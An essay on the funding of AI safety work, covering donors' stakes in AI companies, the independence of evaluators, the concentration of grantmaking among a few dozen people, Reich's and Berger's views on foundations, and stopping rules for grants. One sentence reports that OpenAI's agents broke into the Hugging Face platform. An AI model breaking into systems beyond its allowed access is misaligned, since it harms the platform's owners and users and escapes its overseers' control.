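Coefficient Giving's main donors have reduced one conflict of interest but have not removed this risk. According to James Pollard of the Associated Press (2026), a spokesperson said Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. If the non-profit still holds the shares, the amount available for grants depends on Anthropic's share price.

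### Criticising a donor's company

Stan says independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her example is Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigation shows that a group funded this way can examine a leading company, but it is a weak test of whether the group would be equally hard on Anthropic, since OpenAI is Anthropic's rival.

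Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that groups with this kind of funding are independent at all. He examined the AI Evaluator Forum, twelve organisations that want to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that these charities fund many of the evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He also asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell in place of the AI companies.

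Bak-Coleman applies a standard from METR, a forum member that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR tells its staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict of interest would have "materially less trust in the assessment". An evaluator can fail this standard even if no one changed a result.

There is some evidence from medicine that funding changes results. A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies found that those sponsored by manufacturers had favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. But a manufacturer that pays for a trial of its own drug is much closer to the work than a donor who owns AI shares and gives through a foundation. The comparison is a good reason to disclose funding and check results, but it can't show how large the bias is in AI safety.

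Funding ties also give a group's opponents an easy argument. Crozier (2026) investigated such ties for the conservative Washington Examiner in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Critics may suspect a group with Anthropic-linked money of being too gentle with Anthropic when it praises the company's safety work, and of serving Anthropic's interests when it calls for rules that would bind rivals. Neither suspicion shows that the group is mistaken about the danger.

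A legal right to control a company may not help much either. The OpenAI Foundation has a 26 percent stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion in October, and can appoint the company's board. Fortune (2026) points to OpenAI's earlier non-profit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave. To use its power, a foundation in that position would have to be willing to destroy much of its own wealth.

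### Money or approval

The field has much more money in 2026 than it had a few years ago. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, then $352 million in August 2026 alone. It now says staff time is the main limit on its impact. It also expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets.

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world did this work in March. If they directed $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. That helps an unusual idea with one enthusiast, because the enthusiast doesn't have to win over a committee. But if these few dozen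 grantmakers agree that an approach is hopeless, more money will not help the groups pursuing it.

Money for favoured approaches is therefore no longer the main shortage. Skilled researchers, founders and people who can judge proposals seem scarcer. Approaches that existing funders dislike may still lack money, and work that could lower the value of AI shares has another reason to struggle for funding. Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so groups cannot expect it to fund campaigns for laws. Anthropic has separately given $40 million to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards, but with such gifts the company chooses the political cause.

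There is still little evidence for this kind of neglect, since MIRI found a large donor and the Center for AI Policy may have closed for reasons other than its views. A funder can also dislike an approach because it is bad. To show that the need for funders' approval is the problem, someone would have to collect rejected proposals and have reviewers with different views score them without knowing who had rejected them.

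Having several funders offers some protection. FAR.AI, a research group in Berkeley, had over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. Pooling money can also separate a company from the groups it funds. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI promised $7.5 million for independent research, which it gave to the Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund's total at £27 million, so OpenAI supplied roughly a fifth. OpenAI could decline to give again, but would find it hard to punish one critic among 60 projects.

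### Reich's case for long experiments

In *Just Giving* (2018), Reich offers a narrow defense of foundations, based on their ability to run experiments that take decades. Companies and politicians tend to avoid such experiments because companies need profits soon and politicians need votes soon. A foundation has neither customers nor voters, so it can wait. If an experiment works, Reich argues, the foundation should present it to the public, whose representatives can decide whether to adopt it on a larger scale.

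This defence fits safety research well. Foundations and private donors paid for the work when few voters worried about AI and companies had no product to sell from it. Reich also objects to funders who fund a group for one year, demand measurable results and refuse a second grant without them. He thinks they throw away the main advantage of philanthropy.

He does object to one structure that lets donors wait, the donor-advised fund, because the public pays for the tax deduction at once while the money may sit in an account for decades. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent a year but sets no minimum for donor-advised funds. The firms that manage the accounts earn fees on what remains in them.

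Berger thinks the problem is smaller, since donor-advised funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich answered that the industry does not publish figures for each fund. An average of 20 percent could mean that every fund pays out a fifth of its money, or that one fund in five pays out everything and the rest pay nothing. A safety group with a three-year runway gets no help from a fund that pays nothing in that time.

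Donors who hold money with no plan to use it can fairly be criticized for delay, but a reserve with a purpose is different. A donor who holds back part of her money to renew grants to good groups in 2030 has a reason that outsiders can check. A donor with no plan can give the same explanation, though, so Reich suggests that people who use donor-advised funds commit in advance to paying out 10 or 20 percent a year.

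Reich's objection to private power is harder to answer. He imagines Bill Gates seeing a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and deciding to try it in American schools. Reich says he also has ideas about education when he exercises, but not the money to impose them. He thinks such power deserves scrutiny, especially when tax deductions support it.

Berger sees giving as a way for people to act on their own idea of a good world, whether they have $100 or $10 billion. He adds that some people who need help have no vote. Most of the people a malaria vaccine would save live outside the United States, so they can't press Congress to pay for one. Future generations have no vote either, which is one reason to let private donors protect them, though they also can't tell those donors when they get it wrong.

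Berger's own method makes it even harder for outsiders to judge a funder. Coefficient Giving seeks "hits", and he says perhaps 1 percent of its bets may produce most of the value. If each of 100 independent grants has a 1 percent chance of becoming a hit, there is a 37 percent chance that none does. Both good and bad funders could therefore make 100 grants without a hit. Reich's test of offering successful experiments to the public cannot distinguish between them until there is a success to offer.

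Private donors therefore have a good claim to start safety research that nobody else will pay for, but a weaker claim to decide alone, for decades, which approaches survive. Reich recommends that new donors give through organisations such as Coefficient Giving, because most rich people want to be effective, to spend their money in their lifetimes and to avoid hiring a large staff, but can rarely do all three on their own. That would get money out faster, but would also give more power to the few dozen people who already choose most of the grants. Asterisk, which hosted the conversation, discloses that Coefficient Giving funds it.

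### Limiting the cost of bad work

A fixed term with an agreed review lets a donor be patient without committing indefinitely. The rule for stopping matters as much as the length of the grant. Suppose each review has a 20 percent chance of failing a good group and a 70 percent chance of failing a bad one, independent of earlier reviews. The table compares three stopping rules over five years.

| Rule | Good group: average years of funding | Good group: still funded after five years | Bad group: average years of funding | Bad group: still funded after five years |
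|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review; stop after one bad result | 3.4 | 33% | 1.4 | Less than 1% |
| Yearly review; stop after two bad results in a row | 4.8 | 87% | 3.1 | 14% |
| One review, after five years | 5 | 80% | 5 | 30% |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor gives a group $10 million a year. A bad group costs the donor an average of $14 million under the strictest rule, $31 million if the donor waits for two bad results, and $50 million under a five-year grant with a single late review. Waiting for a second bad result protects a good group nearly as well as the five-year grant and saves $19 million on a bad one. The reason applies beyond this example, since one unlucky review is common but two in a row are much rarer.

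The calculation no longer holds if the same reviewers return each year with the same prejudice. If they dislike a whole approach, a good group that follows it will fail every review, and a second review only delays the end of its funding by a year. Outside reviewers help if they don't share the funder's assumptions. Open Philanthropy's second grant to MIRI, which followed one researcher's enthusiastic review, shows how much the choice of reviewer can matter.

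Medical researchers use stopping rules for a similar reason. In many drug trials, an independent committee reviews the results before the trial ends. Under one common rule, it stops the trial early only if the difference between treatments would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, while the threshold at the end is one in twenty. The committee fixes the rule before it sees any data so that its members can't change the threshold out of hope or panic.

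A donor can also fix how long a group's money will last after she decides to stop giving. For the group that spends $10 million a year, she could give $28 million up front to cover three years, then add about $8.9 million each year to restore the three-year runway, assuming a 4 percent return. If she loses confidence, she stops adding money, and the group has three years to finish its work or find another backer. The most she can lose after changing her mind is those three years of funding, whereas an endowment would have irrevocably committed $250 million at the start.

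Foundations can reduce correlated funding by selling shares. The Wellcome Trust once owned an entire drug company, but between 1986 and 1995 it sold its shares and bought a wide range of investments. It became one of the world's largest funders of medical research and no longer depended on one company's drugs. Anthropic's founders will have to wait before they can do the same, and the OpenAI Foundation would give up influence over OpenAI if it sold much of its stake. Until they diversify, both could hold enough cash or government bonds to cover several years of promised grants.

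Stopping rules are hardest to write for research whose results nobody can measure, but donors can still tie them to the assumptions behind the work. In 2016, for example, given the doubts about MIRI's mathematics, MIRI and Open Philanthropy could have agreed to shift most of the money elsewhere if deep learning still dominated the field in 2021 and no leading developer had found a use for the mathematics. Such a rule might have ended useful work too soon, but both sides would have known in advance what would decide the funding.
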